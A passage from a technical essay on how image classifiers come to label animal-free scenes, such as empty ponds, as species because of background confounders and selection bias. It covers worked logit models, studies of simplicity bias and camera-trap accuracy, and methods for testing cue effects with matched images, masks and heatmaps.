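Some images involve both visual similarity and a confounder. Nguyen and colleagues' "starfish" image contains orange, which is a feature of the starfish itself, and blue, which is a cue from the surrounding water. Both colors probably helped to raise the score.

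It is harder to explain why a classifier might label a photograph of a red flower "ruby-throated hummingbird". Male ruby-throated hummingbirds have red throats, and hummingbirds often feed at red flowers. The classifier may have matched the flower's red to the throat, or it may have learned that these birds and red flowers appear together in photographs. A single feature for small red patches could detect both throats and flowers. Training would then increase its weight for both reasons, and nobody could tell from the final weight how much each had contributed.

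Stripes raise a similar problem. Li and colleagues found that networks were highly confident on striped textures, but confidence alone does not tell us whether the label was "zebra", the obvious guess, or even an animal. If a network labels a picture of striped cloth "zebra", the cause is probably resemblance, because zebras seldom appear with striped cloth. If it labels tall grass "tiger", the cause could be resemblance or co-occurrence, since the stalks and shadows look like a tiger's stripes and tigers often stand in tall grass.

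Camouflaged animals are the most difficult case because they look like the places where they live. A classifier might label a photograph of bare bark as a bark-coloured moth because the bark resembles the moth or because bark is the moth's usual background. One could test this by training a classifier with photographs that show the moth only against other backgrounds. If it still labelled bare bark as the moth, resemblance alone would be enough to produce the label.

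## How habitat and other confounders become evidence for a species

A classifier can learn to treat bark as evidence for a moth, or a lake as evidence for a duck, only if the two often appear together in its training photographs. This can happen for several reasons, not all of which involve a confounder in the strict sense of a common cause.

### Why species and backgrounds go together

Habitat is the clearest case of a confounder. Wetlands have both open water and herons, so photographs taken there tend to show both. The choice of camera site has the same effect. A camera at a pond records water in every frame and mostly waterbirds, while a camera on a moor records heather and grouse. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, uses an animal's environment as its example of confounding in ImageNet, because the environment, which the dataset doesn't record, determines the background.

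A bird feeder is different because it attracts greenfinches, so the two can appear together without a common cause. There may also be one, since gardens with feeders often have hedges that greenfinches like.

Photographers create a third kind of link by choosing what to record. Suppose a photographer comes across 100 herons by water and 100 in fields, and as many crows in each place. The photographer keeps all the herons by water but only 20 of those in fields, because they look dull against the stubble, and keeps 50 crows from each place. In the resulting collection, 83% of the herons are by water, compared with 50% of the crows, even though both species were evenly split between the two habitats when the photographer found them. Statisticians call this selection. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, treat it separately from confounding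 because it links two variables through a condition for getting into the sample rather than through a shared cause.

Machine-learning papers often blur the distinction between confounding and selection bias. In *Causality-aware counterfactual confounding adjustment for feature representations learned by deep models*, Chaibub Neto (2020) describes an image collection with cows from French organic farms and camels from Middle Eastern deserts. Choosing these places links cows to green landscapes and camels to beige ones. Chaibub Neto treats this as selection but still calls the landscape's colour a confounder. *Decompose-and-Compose* (2024) draws the environment as a hidden common cause, then describes it as mainly sample selection bias.

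*Generative Interventions for Causal Learning* (2020) argues that a background and a label must have a common cause if they occur together more often than chance would predict. This assumes that backgrounds do not cause labels (a hand in the picture does not make an object a ladle) and that the correlation does not come from how the images were selected. Both assumptions are doubtful for wildlife, because feeders attract greenfinches and photographers choose what to photograph.

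Statisticians have not settled on a formal definition of a confounder either, according to *On the definition of a confounder* (2013). They traditionally counted any variable that precedes the supposed cause and is associated with both it and the outcome, but adjusting for some of those variables introduces bias instead of removing it. The paper roughly defines a confounder as a member of a set of variables that removes confounding when adjusted for, where no smaller part of the set would be enough. Habitat can meet this definition for the link between water and herons, but the feeder is not a confounder of its own effect on greenfinches.

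Feeders may be common in greenfinch photographs because they attracted the birds, because the gardens had both, or because photographers liked pictures of birds on feeders. Training cannot distinguish these cases, because it uses only the photographs and their labels. Suppose that 60% of the greenfinch photographs show a feeder and 5% of the photographs of other birds do. Whatever the reason, the presence of a feeder then multiplies the odds of "greenfinch" by 12, which adds about 2.5 to the gap between logits.

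The reason a species is linked to its surroundings matters when the classifier is used somewhere else. A feeder in a new garden may also attract greenfinches, but a fountain in a shopping centre won't attract herons. In Chaibub Neto's second imaginary collection, the cows are from semi-arid African grassland and the camels are from the Sahara. Background colour is a weaker clue there because the cows' pasture is also beige in the dry season. Even if feeders attract greenfinches everywhere, a picture of a feeder doesn't necessarily include a greenfinch.

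### A model with an animal and a background

Ming and colleagues worked out mathematically what the best classifier does with such a link. Their model has two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, which can stand for waterbirds and landbirds. Each image has animal features and background features. In the simplest version there is one of each, a and b, and both follow normal distributions:

a has mean yμ_a and variance σ_a², and b has mean yμ_b and variance σ_b².

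So waterbirds tend to have positive values of both features and landbirds negative values. To see how much a value of a should count, compare how probable it is in the two classes. The logarithm of that ratio is

[(a + μ_a)² − (a − μ_a)²] / (2σ_a²) = (2μ_a/σ_a²) a.

The same calculation works for b. The two features vary independently within each class, so their contributions add up. If η is the share of waterbirds, the log-odds of "waterbird" (the gap between the two classes' logits, which can serve as a single logit here) are

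logit = (2μ_a/σ_a²) a + (2μ_b/σ_b²) b + log(η/(1 − η)).

No other rule makes fewer errors on images from this distribution. A feature gets a large weight if its average differs a lot between classes and its values vary little within each class. The weight does not depend on whether the feature describes the bird or the lake behind it.

If both means and both variances are 1 and the classes are equally common, the formula becomes

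logit = 2a + 2b.

A classifier that used only the animal would have a logit of 2a. Here are both classifiers' probabilities for some invented images.

| Image | a | b | Probability of "waterbird" | Using only the animal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 1 | 1 | 98% | 88% |
| Waterbird on land | 1 | −1 | 50% | 88% |
| Empty lake | 0 | 1.5 | 95% | 50% |
| Empty lake, stronger water signal | 0 | 2.3 | 99% | 50% |
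| Boat with a slightly duck-like outline | 0.5 | 1.5 | 98% | 73% |

The empty lake gets a much higher probability than a real waterbird on land. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes the same reversal, in which a biased boundary between the classes gives high confidence to images with only the cue and low confidence to animals on unusual backgrounds. Visual similarity and a cue can also combine, as in the boat image, where the boat's outline and the water both add to the logit.

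Theorem 1 in Ming and colleagues' paper generalises the rows for the empty lakes. It concerns an image whose content contributes nothing to the choice between the classes, which here means a = 0. If the background has a weight of 2β, the probability of "waterbird" is c when

b = (1/2β) × log[c(1 − η) / (η(1 − c))].

This has a solution for every c between 0 and 1, so for any confidence level below 100%, there is a possible image without an animal that reaches it. With β = 1 and equal classes, b must be about 2.3 for 99% confidence and about 3.5 for 99.9%.

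The theorem proves that such images exist in the model, but not that anyone will come across them. A normal distribution has no upper limit, whereas a photograph can only be so watery. To say how common the mistake is, we need to know which backgrounds the empty images have. If empty lakes had the same values of b as the waterbird images in training, 84% of them would get the label "waterbird", 32% with at least 95% confidence and about 10% with at least 99%. If the empty images came from car parks, these figures would not apply. (Ming and colleagues' own tests with real networks did find that most empty water scenes got the label "waterbird".)

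### Why more sites may not remove the cue

Ming and colleagues show that using photographs from several sites isn't guaranteed to solve the problem, even though a cue that works at one site may fail at another. Their full model has many background features, whose averages differ from one environment to the next.

Suppose waterbirds are associated with open water but not reeds at a pond, and with reeds but not open water at a marsh. Neither feature is reliable at both sites, but their sum separates waterbirds from landbirds equally well at each. A method that looks for rules that hold at every training site would accept this sum as a rule.

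Such a combination always exists if there are at least as many background features as sites and the sites' average backgrounds are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. In this example, a third site where waterbirds stand on bare mud would break the rule, but a network that also had a feature for mud could add it to the sum. Networks usually have hundreds of features, so a training set with a few dozen sites may allow many such combinations.

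### Why training keeps the cue

Using the background reduces errors on images like those in training. In the example with unit means and variances, the animal feature alone gives the right label for 84% of images, and adding the background raises this to 92%. Training that rewards only correct labels therefore favors using both. Ming and colleagues also give conditions under which a classifier that uses only the background beats one that uses only the animal. This might happen when the animals are small, blurred or half hidden.

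A network may also rely on a cue more than its usefulness justifies. One reason is simplicity bias, the tendency to prefer simple rules. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with the task of telling white swans from bears. A very simple rule based on colour separates most of the pictures and fails only for polar bears, while a rule based on shape would separate nearly all of them but is more complicated.

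Shah and colleagues trained networks on images that joined a handwritten 0 or 1 to a photograph of a car or a truck. Zeros always came with cars and ones with trucks, so either half was enough to determine the label. The networks used only the digits. Swapping the photographs at random left their outputs essentially unchanged, and their confidence stayed high even when the photograph contradicted the digit. In some of the study's artificial datasets, networks used only the simplest feature even when it was less reliable than the more complicated ones.

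That result may be too extreme to apply generally. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisited the task with digits and photographs and found, by examining the most important components of what networks learn, that they do pick up information from the photographs. Simplicity bias is better understood as a tendency that depends on the data than as a complete failure to learn more complex features.

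*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition for when the cue comes out ahead in a very small linear model. The animal feature has strength β_c and always matches the label. The cue has strength β_s and matches the label in a fraction α of the images. The condition is

β_s(2α − 1) > β_c.

If a model starts with zero weights, the first training step increases the weight of the animal feature in proportion to its strength, β_c, and the weight of the cue in proportion to β_s(2α − 1), where β_s is the cue's strength and α is the share of images in which it matches the label. The factor 2α − 1 appears because the images where the cue is wrong cancel out some of those where it is right. If the cue matches the label 95% of the time, it needs to be only about 1.1 times as strong as the animal feature to get the larger weight at first. At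 75%, it needs to be twice as strong. A lake that fills the frame behind a small duck could well be strong enough.

The training method also affects how much a misleading cue harms a classifier. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compared stochastic gradient descent, the standard method, with Muon, a newer one that learns features more evenly. Muon did better when the misleading cue was strong, but gradient descent did better when the cue was faint, because it tends to learn the dominant feature, which was then the real one.

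### How the amount of data changes the choice

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain the preference for simple rules as a trade-off between two costs. One is the number of bits needed to describe the rule. The other is the number of extra bits needed to correct the rule's predictions, which grows with the number of training examples N:

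total cost = cost of the rule + N × extra cost per example.

In an invented example, the rule "water means waterbird" takes 100 bits plus 0.5 bits per photograph, and a rule based on the bird's shape takes 1,000 bits plus 0.1 bits per photograph. The water rule takes fewer bits in total up to 2,250 photographs, and after that the shape rule does. More data helps here because the water rule's mistakes add up.

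But a network could also learn a third rule, in which it recognises each individual camera site and combines the bird's shape with that site's usual species. If this rule needs 5,000 bits plus 0.05 bits per photograph, it starts to need the fewest bits of the three at 80,000 photographs. With that much data, the network again depends on the background, but in a more elaborate way.

Marty and colleagues found both changes in experiments where networks had to tell whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. When colour was a simple but unreliable cue, networks trained on little data used colour, and networks trained on more data used shape. In another version, where small watermarks identified the source of each image, networks relied most on shape at intermediate amounts of data, then on the watermarks as the data increased. Across settings, the predicted and observed switching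 points had a correlation of 0.976. However, the networks changed over gradually, while the theory predicts a sudden switch. Wildlife photographs also contain many partly reliable cues that these experiments did not have.

One would expect classifiers trained on camera-trap images to learn this more elaborate rule, since each camera photographs the same scene thousands of times. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026), which presents a model for British mammals, says that such models "tend to learn the cameras as much as the animals".

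### Accuracy at familiar and unfamiliar cameras

Much of the evidence for this goes back to *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, a 2018 paper that tested classifiers on pictures from twenty camera traps. A classifier given whole images was wrong 19.06% of the time at sites that had supplied training pictures and 41.04% at new sites. With only a crop around each animal, the error rates were 8.14% and 19.56%.

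Camera traps fire automatically, so photographers' choices of individual shots could not have caused the gap. But the mix of species differed between sites, so a classifier that recognised the site could use that to guess the species. Fergus gives the same interpretation, that classifiers use the background that recurs in a fixed camera's images.

The two-feature example produces a similar drop. If waterbirds and landbirds at a new site are equally likely to appear on either background, the classifier that uses both features falls from 92% to 71% accuracy, while the one that uses only the animal stays at 84%.

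The gap in error rates between familiar and new sites probably has causes besides the background. New sites have different lighting and camera angles, and animals may be further away. Cropping removed most of the background and roughly halved the errors at both kinds of site, but the error rate at new sites was still more than twice as high. The strip of background left around the animal in a crop may explain some of the remaining gap, but we can't tell how much from these error rates.

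Later work has found similar gaps. Fergus cites a study by Schneider and colleagues in which the best of six networks was 95.6% accurate at its training sites in Canadian parks and 68.7% accurate elsewhere. Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo report a much larger drop in accuracy in *WildIng* (2026), from 84.77% to 16.17%, for a version of the image-and-text model CLIP that they trained on African camera-trap pictures and tested on American ones. But the two continents also have different animals, so this drop is weak evidence about the effect of backgrounds alone. *SatoyamaCT* (2026), a paper presenting a set of night-time test pictures from Japanese farmland and woods, still describes the loss of accuracy at new locations as a central challenge.

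All these tests used pictures of animals, so they do not measure how often classifiers give species labels to empty frames. They do show that classifiers depend on the site, which makes such labels more likely. *The iWildCam 2021 Competition Dataset* (2021) reports that wind in the trees and other non-animal triggers may account for up to 70% of the photographs at a location. These empty frames show the same background that the classifier may have learned to associate with the local species.

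### Cues that extend a class and cues that classes share

In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues call a cue harmful if it is enough to make a classifier predict a class that isn't in the picture. They distinguish two ways this can happen.

In a spurious class extension, the classifier applies a label to things outside the class. For example, the ImageNet class "hummingbird" in effect grows to include bird feeders. This doesn't necessarily lower the classifier's test score, because the test pictures may include no empty feeders, so the mistake can go unnoticed until someone uses the classifier on ordinary photographs.

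A classifier can learn to treat a hummingbird feeder as evidence for a hummingbird even if most hummingbird pictures don't show one. Neuhaus and colleagues found a feeder in 15% of the hummingbird pictures in the training set and part of one in another 15%. But hummingbird feeders appeared in no other class, so within that set a feeder perfectly predicted the label "hummingbird".

A spurious shared feature is a cue that appears in two classes but more often in one of them. In ImageNet, jets of water appear with both fireboats and fountains, but more often with fireboats in the training set, so the classifier may label a fountain "fireboat". The feeder can cause this mistake too. Some of its parts imitate flowers, a cue shared by hummingbird and bee pictures, and classifiers labelled some photographs of bees on feeders "hummingbird".

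When a picture contains no animal, an animals-only classifier makes a class extension whichever species it names. When species share a background cue, the sharing affects which species the classifier names and how confident it is. Suppose water appears in 80% of duck photographs and 40% of otter photographs, and the two classes are equally common. Water alone makes "duck" twice as probable as "otter", so the classifier would tend to label an empty lake "duck" even though water is also a cue for otters.

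Sometimes a background is evidence for a group of species without favouring any one of them. *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) presents a set of artificial dog pictures with this pattern. In one version, bulldogs and dachshunds both appear in deserts and jungles during training, while two other breeds have different backgrounds. If an empty desert added 3 to the logits of both bulldog and dachshund, and the four breeds' logits were otherwise equal, bulldog and dachshund would each get a probability of about 48%. Something else in the image, perhaps a dog-shaped rock, would have to break the tie. A classifier with many species from the same habitat may therefore be less confident about an empty scene than one with a single species per habitat.

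### When context is good evidence

Using the background can be sensible. A birdwatcher who sees a dark shape on the sea will think of a cormorant before a crow, and would make more mistakes by ignoring the sea. Neuhaus et al. and Lynch et al. acknowledge that people use context. Some wildlife software also uses it deliberately. For example, SpeciesNet, a classifier with more than 2,000 labels, filters its answers by the country where the picture was taken, as *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) describes.

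Removing context can also make a classifier worse. Chaibub Neto trained networks on coloured digits and then removed the influence of colour from their features. This improved performance when the link between colour and label changed in the test pictures, but lowered it when the link stayed the same. Veitch and colleagues conclude that whether an association counts as spurious depends on what the model is for.

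The objection is correct for pictures that contain one of the trained species. In those pictures, the background helps the classifier choose between species, as in the two-feature example, where it raised accuracy from 84% to 92%. An empty picture has no correct species to choose, but the classifier still uses the background to pick one. The better the background separates species, the more confident the wrong answer will be.

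## How to test whether a confounder caused the label

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a pond with no animals in it "heron". The water may have caused the label, but the classifier may also label many empty scenes "heron" because herons were common in training, or a grey post in the shallows may look like a heron. One photograph isn't enough to distinguish these explanations, so a researcher can sort test images by whether they show the animal and whether they show the suspected cue.

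| | Water | No water |
|---|---|---|
| Heron | Heron in a pond | Heron in a stubble field |
| No animal | Empty pond | Empty stubble field |

The pictures with herons show how much the classifier depends on water to recognise one, and the pictures without animals show whether water is enough to produce the label. The two results can differ greatly. Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021), in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, examined a network that detects tennis rackets in everyday photographs. The network found 86.6% of the rackets in pictures with people but only 41.2% in pictures without people, a gap of 45.4 points. In pictures without a racket, the presence of a person changed its accuracy by only 0.5 points. The network relied on people to find rackets, but it rarely reported a racket just because a person was there. Unlike an animals-only classifier, however, it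 could output "no racket".

### The cue effect

For labels on images without animals, the comparison is between the empty pond and the empty field. The cue effect for species k is

cue effect = P(species k | no animal, cue) − P(species k | no animal, no cue),

where each P is the share of images that get the label k. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, use the same four groups and the same subtraction for models that answer questions about pictures.

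The second term is the baseline, which includes everything that leads to the label "heron" without water, such as class frequencies and heron-shaped posts. If a classifier labels 62% of empty ponds "heron" and also labels 62% of empty fields "heron", the cue effect is zero, despite the high rate on ponds.

If all the classes are species, a cue's effects on the species labels add up to zero, because every image gets exactly one label with or without the cue. When water makes "heron" 44 points more common, it makes the other species labels 44 points less common in total. The cue effect therefore measures how the cue changes which species the classifier chooses, not why it gives an empty pond a species label at all.

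In an invented example, a researcher tests a classifier on 1,000 water scenes and 1,000 dry scenes, none with an animal, matched by camera type, season and time of day. The researcher then retrains the classifier on photographs in which each species appears as often with water as without it, and repeats the test on the same scenes.

| Training photographs | Water scenes labelled "heron" | Dry scenes labelled "heron" | Cue effect |
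|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 620 of 1,000 | 180 of 1,000 | 44 points |
| Habitats balanced | 260 of 1,000 | 190 of 1,000 | 7 points |

The 37-point difference depended on the link between herons and water in the original training set. The other 7 points could come from visual similarity, if ripples look a little like grey plumage, or from a related cue that the researcher didn't balance, such as reeds.

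With 1,000 independent images in each group, the 95% margin of error on each cue effect is about 4 points, so 7 points is probably not just noise. The margin would be wider if the scenes came from only a few ponds. Two networks trained on the same photographs can also differ, so a careful researcher would train several on each set.

### Changing the cue, the animal or the training set

Matching real photographs tests the classifier on pictures it could actually be given. But besides water, ponds have reeds and reflections of the sky that fields lack, and matching only removes the differences that the researcher thought of. If a pond dries out in summer, the same camera can photograph it wet and dry, but then the season changes too.

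Editing the cue out of an image gives a more closely matched comparison. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, compare each image with a copy that lacks the cue and measure how far the logit of the network's chosen class falls. They discard pairs in which the removal failed, changed other content or left obvious traces. One of their datasets, Waterbirds, consists of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, so they could change the background without altering the bird.

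These measurements differ slightly from the cue effect. Wang and Lu wanted to study how a cue's influence travels through a network, so they kept only pairs in which the logit fell by more than a set amount. An average over those pairs would exaggerate how much the network usually relies on the cue. A fall in one logit also leaves the label unchanged if the other logits fall by the same amount. Someone testing the "heron" label should therefore compare labels, or the gaps between logits.

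Wang and Lu also tried removing the cue inside the network by replacing the internal values at the cue's location with values from the edited copy. Doing this in early layers undid much of the cue's effect, but it typically stopped working about 57% to 66% of the way through the network. By then, information about the cue had spread to other locations. Replacing only the values at the pond's location in a late layer could therefore make the water seem unimportant when it had already affected the result.

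Another option is to remove the animal and keep its background. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues did this in *Noise or Signal* (2020) with nine broad ImageNet classes, seven of them animal groups such as birds, fish and insects. They covered the rectangle around each object with tiles of the surrounding background. Networks trained on ordinary pictures of the nine classes still gave the missing object's label to 42% to 46% of these images, compared with 11% for guessing. Networks trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes did so for only 12% to 21%. Xiao and colleagues tested whether the finer classes or the larger training set explained the difference, and found no evidence that either did.

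This test shows that the background alone can lead to the right label, but not which part of the background leads to it. It can also miss a cue. If the duck is removed from a photo and the network labels the remaining water "heron", that counts as an error, even though the water may have caused the label.

Retraining on different photographs tests the training correlation most directly, because the test images stay the same. When Xiao and colleagues trained a network on objects pasted onto random backgrounds, it identified the missing object in only about 15% of background-only images, and its accuracy on ordinary pictures also fell. But retraining produces a new network, so this method tests what a type of network learns from certain data, and a classifier already in use may have learned something else.

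The retraining also has to avoid other changes that could affect the label. Plumb and colleagues define a balanced set in which the main object is as common as before, and the cue appears in half of the pictures with the object and half of those without it. If balancing made herons rarer, the model might assign the "heron" label less often for that reason alone.

Retraining on balanced data breaks the link between herons and water, whether the link came from habitat or from the photographers' choices. So a researcher also has to know how people collected the pictures before calling habitat a confounder in the strict sense.

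### What masks add to an image

The simplest way to remove something from a picture is to paint over it, but the paint can also affect the label. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) gave a ResNet-50 ImageNet pictures with small squares blacked out. As they blacked out more squares, the model's labels shifted towards "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". The labels changed quickly even when they blacked out the least important squares first. An animals-only classifier has no crossword class, so it would have to label the same pattern as an animal, perhaps a black-and-white species.

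The shape of the mask can also reveal the animal. In one version of their test, Xiao and colleagues blacked out the object along its outline instead of covering it with a rectangle. Masking a heron this way leaves a heron-shaped hole, so a "heron" label would be poor evidence that the water caused the label. A shadow or reflection left in the picture causes the same problem.

Jain and colleagues found two ways to reduce the effect of masks. One was to train a ResNet-50 on pictures with half of the squares missing, after which it changed its labels much less often. The other was to use a vision transformer, which processes an image as a collection of squares, so a researcher can leave some out instead of painting them black. The transformer they tested mostly kept its original label, and when the label changed, the new one was usually related to the old one.

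A good control is to make the same kind of edit in both groups. Xiao and colleagues pasted objects onto backgrounds from other pictures of the same class, and then onto backgrounds from random classes. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet was 96.2% accurate on the original pictures, 82.3% with same-class backgrounds and 76.3% with random ones. The effect of the class mismatch is the 6-point difference between the two edited groups. Comparing random backgrounds with the originals would overstate it at 20 points, because accuracy fell by about 14 points even with a background of the right class.

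Plumb and colleagues point out that training on edited pictures can create a new cue. If a researcher covers people with grey boxes only in pictures of tennis rackets, a grey box always indicates a racket. They therefore try to add equal numbers of edited pictures with and without rackets, and measure the gaps in accuracy only on unedited photographs.

### Why heatmaps are weak evidence

A heatmap colours the parts of an image by their estimated influence on the label. It is much quicker to make than a matched set of photographs. However, a heatmap that highlights the water in a photograph of a pond without animals does not prove that the water caused the label.

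The best-known example is the husky and wolf classifier from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. They chose 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The resulting classifier labelled a picture "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light area at the bottom. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, then the same pictures with the most influential regions marked. The number of students who mentioned snow or the background as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25, and the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3.

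Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately made a bad classifier, so their example can't show how often ordinary training produces a snow detector. They also had no comparison group of students who looked at the pictures twice without heatmaps. The ten pictures included a wolf without snow and a husky with snow, both labelled wrongly. Such pictures help reveal whether a classifier is using the snow or the animal, and 12 students suspected the snow before seeing any heatmap.

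Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, ran a harder test with dog photographs and X-rays. They added a cue (a text tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background) to the training pictures of one class. They then added the cue to pictures the network had put in other classes, and counted it as learned only if more than 85% of these pictures switched to the cue's class. In the normal networks used for comparison, fewer than 10% switched.

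Adebayo and colleagues then compared four kinds of heatmap with an ideal map that highlights only the cue. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the maps for dog pictures with a tag scored 0.71 to 0.88 when the network relied on the tag and 0.73 to 0.81 when it did not. A bright tag on such a map is therefore almost no evidence that the network uses the tag. The difference was clearer on X-rays of hands, where the maps scored 0.65 to 0.81 for networks that relied on the tag and 0.46 to 0.61 for normal ones.

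None of the heatmaps reliably revealed a dependence on the blurred background. As a confounder, water may be more like the blur than the tag, since it often covers much of the picture and has no single place for a heatmap to highlight.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Participants who were not warned about possible cues did not clearly reject the faulty classifiers, whichever explanation method they used. Among those who were warned, only users of a method called TCAV rejected them. TCAV measures the influence of a concept that the user names in advance, so the user must already suspect a particular cue.

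Heatmaps can also make a real cue look unimportant. In an example from Plumb and colleagues, a heatmap of a tennis picture suggested that the network did not rely on the player to detect the racket. But the network failed to detect the racket when they removed the player from the picture, and still detected a racket when they removed the racket instead.

Some heatmap methods also have the masking problem. LIME, the method used in the husky study, masks regions of an image and records how the output changes. When Jain and colleagues filled the masked regions with eight different colours, the maps for a ResNet-50 agreed with each other barely more than random maps would.

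Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reply that heatmaps contain more information than people can see in them. For each of three cues, they used pictures of simple shapes to train 100 networks that relied on the cue and 100 that did not. A separate program learned to tell from a heatmap which kind of network had produced it. It was right 72% to 83% of the time on networks it had not seen, compared with 50% for guessing. This is good evidence that the information exists, but the program needed many networks whose reliance on the cue was already known. Someone with one wildlife classifier and an unknown cue doesn't have those, so a heatmap is more useful to them for suggesting a cue to test with matched pictures.

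### Test images that distort the result

The choice of test images can produce a large cue effect or hide one. If a researcher collects empty ponds because a classifier labelled them "heron", the classifier will label 100% of that collection "heron". If the researcher chooses empty fields the same way, the rate for fields will also be 100%, and the cue effect will be zero. ImageNet-O has a milder form of this problem because its pictures were chosen for one network's high confidence. To estimate how often a mistake happens, researchers need to choose the pictures before they see the classifier's labels.

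Choosing pictures because the classifier is confident can also favour those it labels correctly. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random pictures from each of several out-of-distribution (OOD) test sets for ImageNet. Leaving out unclear cases, they found objects from ImageNet's 1,000 classes in 20.2% of the pictures from ImageNet-O, 25.6% from Textures, 57.0% from Species and 59.5% from Places.

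Some of these pictures came from categories that overlap with a trained class, such as "hayfield" with "hay". Others contained an object from a trained class, such as a plane in a picture of the sky. The "striped" pictures in Textures often show zebras, so the label "zebra" may be correct for some pictures used as OOD examples.

Contamination, where out-of-distribution (OOD) test images contain trained classes, can make a better classifier look worse. One picture of a flying fox, which is not an ImageNet class, had oranges in the background, and orange is an ImageNet class. A vision transformer recognised the oranges and was penalised for being confident about an OOD image. A ResNet-50 guessed "squirrel monkey" with low confidence and was credited with rejecting the picture. For one strong detection method, more than 85% of the apparent false positives on the Species dataset contained a trained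 class.

Bitterwolf and colleagues made a replacement called NINCO, with 5,879 pictures that they checked one by one. More than half of its 64 classes come from the Species dataset, so it mostly tests classifiers on unfamiliar living things rather than on scenes without animals. Whether a picture is contaminated also depends on the classifier. ImageNet has a class for lakeshores, so a picture of a lagoon is a bad OOD picture for an ImageNet model, but it is a good one for an animal classifier if no animal is in it.

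Hidden animals matter most when they are more common in one group than the other, as herons would be at ponds. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 water scenes in the invented example contain a distant heron that the researcher overlooked, and both classifiers label all 50 correctly. Removing those pictures lowers the original cue effect only from 44 to 42 points, but it lowers the effect after retraining from 7 to about 3. The same problem affects camera-trap frames that reviewers wrongly marked as empty.

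The labels on pictures that do contain animals need checking too. *Bugs in the Data* (Luccioni and Rolnick, 2022) reports that experts found wrong labels on 12.3% of the wild-animal pictures in ImageNet's validation set. In the black-footed ferret class, 98% of the labels were wrong, mostly because the pictures showed pet ferrets. Also, 11.9% of the wild-animal classes overlapped with another class. A classifier can therefore appear to fail on an animal in an unusual place when the picture's label is wrong.

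Finally, the two groups may differ in how people took the pictures. If the ponds come from a photo-sharing site and the fields from camera traps, the comparison changes the conditions as well as the content. Yang and colleagues show how much conditions can affect OOD scores. An ImageNet photograph of an ostrich first scored higher than 99% of their OOD pictures under a detection method called ViM. After they zoomed in on the ostrich, it scored higher than only 61.6%, although the classifier still gave the right label with 98% confidence.

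They also ran several detection methods on networks with random weights. No image is familiar to an untrained network, so a score that measures familiarity should perform at chance. Instead, the methods tended to score blurred pictures as unfamiliar and noisy ones as familiar.

To limit such effects, Yang and colleagues built ImageNet-OOD from the same larger collection as the standard ImageNet classes. They left out every class of living organism because those categories overlap in confusing ways, and the resulting set has 31,807 pictures in 637 classes. ViM had beaten the largest softmax probability by 4.3 points of AUROC on an older test set, but it had no advantage on ImageNet-OOD. For the heron test, the simplest precaution is to photograph the wet and dry scenes with the same cameras and process the files the same way.

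## Experiments with images that show the cue but not the animal

Ming and colleagues ran a version of the pond test in 2021 with Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Pasting lets researchers set how often each kind of bird appears on each background. They trained ResNet-18 networks to label the bird as a waterbird or a landbird. Then they gave the networks land and water scenes from the Places photograph collection, with no birds pasted in.

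On average, the networks labelled 93.9% of the water scenes "waterbird" and 80.7% of the land scenes "landbird". There were only two labels, so they labelled the other 19.3% of the land scenes "waterbird". The cue effect of water on that label is therefore 93.9 − 19.3 = 74.6 percentage points. Class frequency can't explain this difference, because the same networks labelled both sets of scenes. It would also favour "landbird", since the standard Waterbirds training set has more than three landbirds for every waterbird, according to the counts in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026).

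Ming and colleagues trained networks on data with several strengths of correlation between birds and backgrounds, but they do not state which strength these shares refer to. The shares probably come from networks trained with some correlation, because networks trained without any would be unlikely to associate water with waterbirds. Separate figures for networks trained without the correlation would have shown how much of the 75 points depends on it.

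They also trained networks to tell grey hair from other hair in photographs of celebrities, where 82.9% of the grey-haired people were men. These networks labelled 86.5% of bald men "grey hair". We can't calculate a cue effect without a similar figure for bald women. The networks might have given most bald people that label, whether male or female, perhaps because a bare scalp looks more like grey hair than like dark hair.

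### How much the training correlation matters

In the Waterbirds experiments, the correlation r is the share of waterbirds shown on water, which equals the share of landbirds shown on land. At r = 0.5 the background is unrelated to the type of bird, and at r = 0.9 it matches the type nine times out of ten. Ming and colleagues used the energy score, which combines all the logits into one number, to test whether a detector could reject the birdless scenes. The table gives the FPR95, with the bird pictures as the in-distribution images.

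| Test images | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birdless land and water | 59.9% | 74.2% | 74.4% |
| Other scenes (iSUN) | 19.7% | 43.2% | 57.4% |
| Other scenes (LSUN) | 22.6% | 43.3% | 52.7% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 15.3% | 25.5% | 43.9% |

The birdless scenes were already hard to reject at r = 0.5, where 59.9% of them passed even though there was no spurious correlation. Every training picture had land or water behind the bird, so the networks' features probably responded to these backgrounds anyway, and removing the bird may not have changed the score much.

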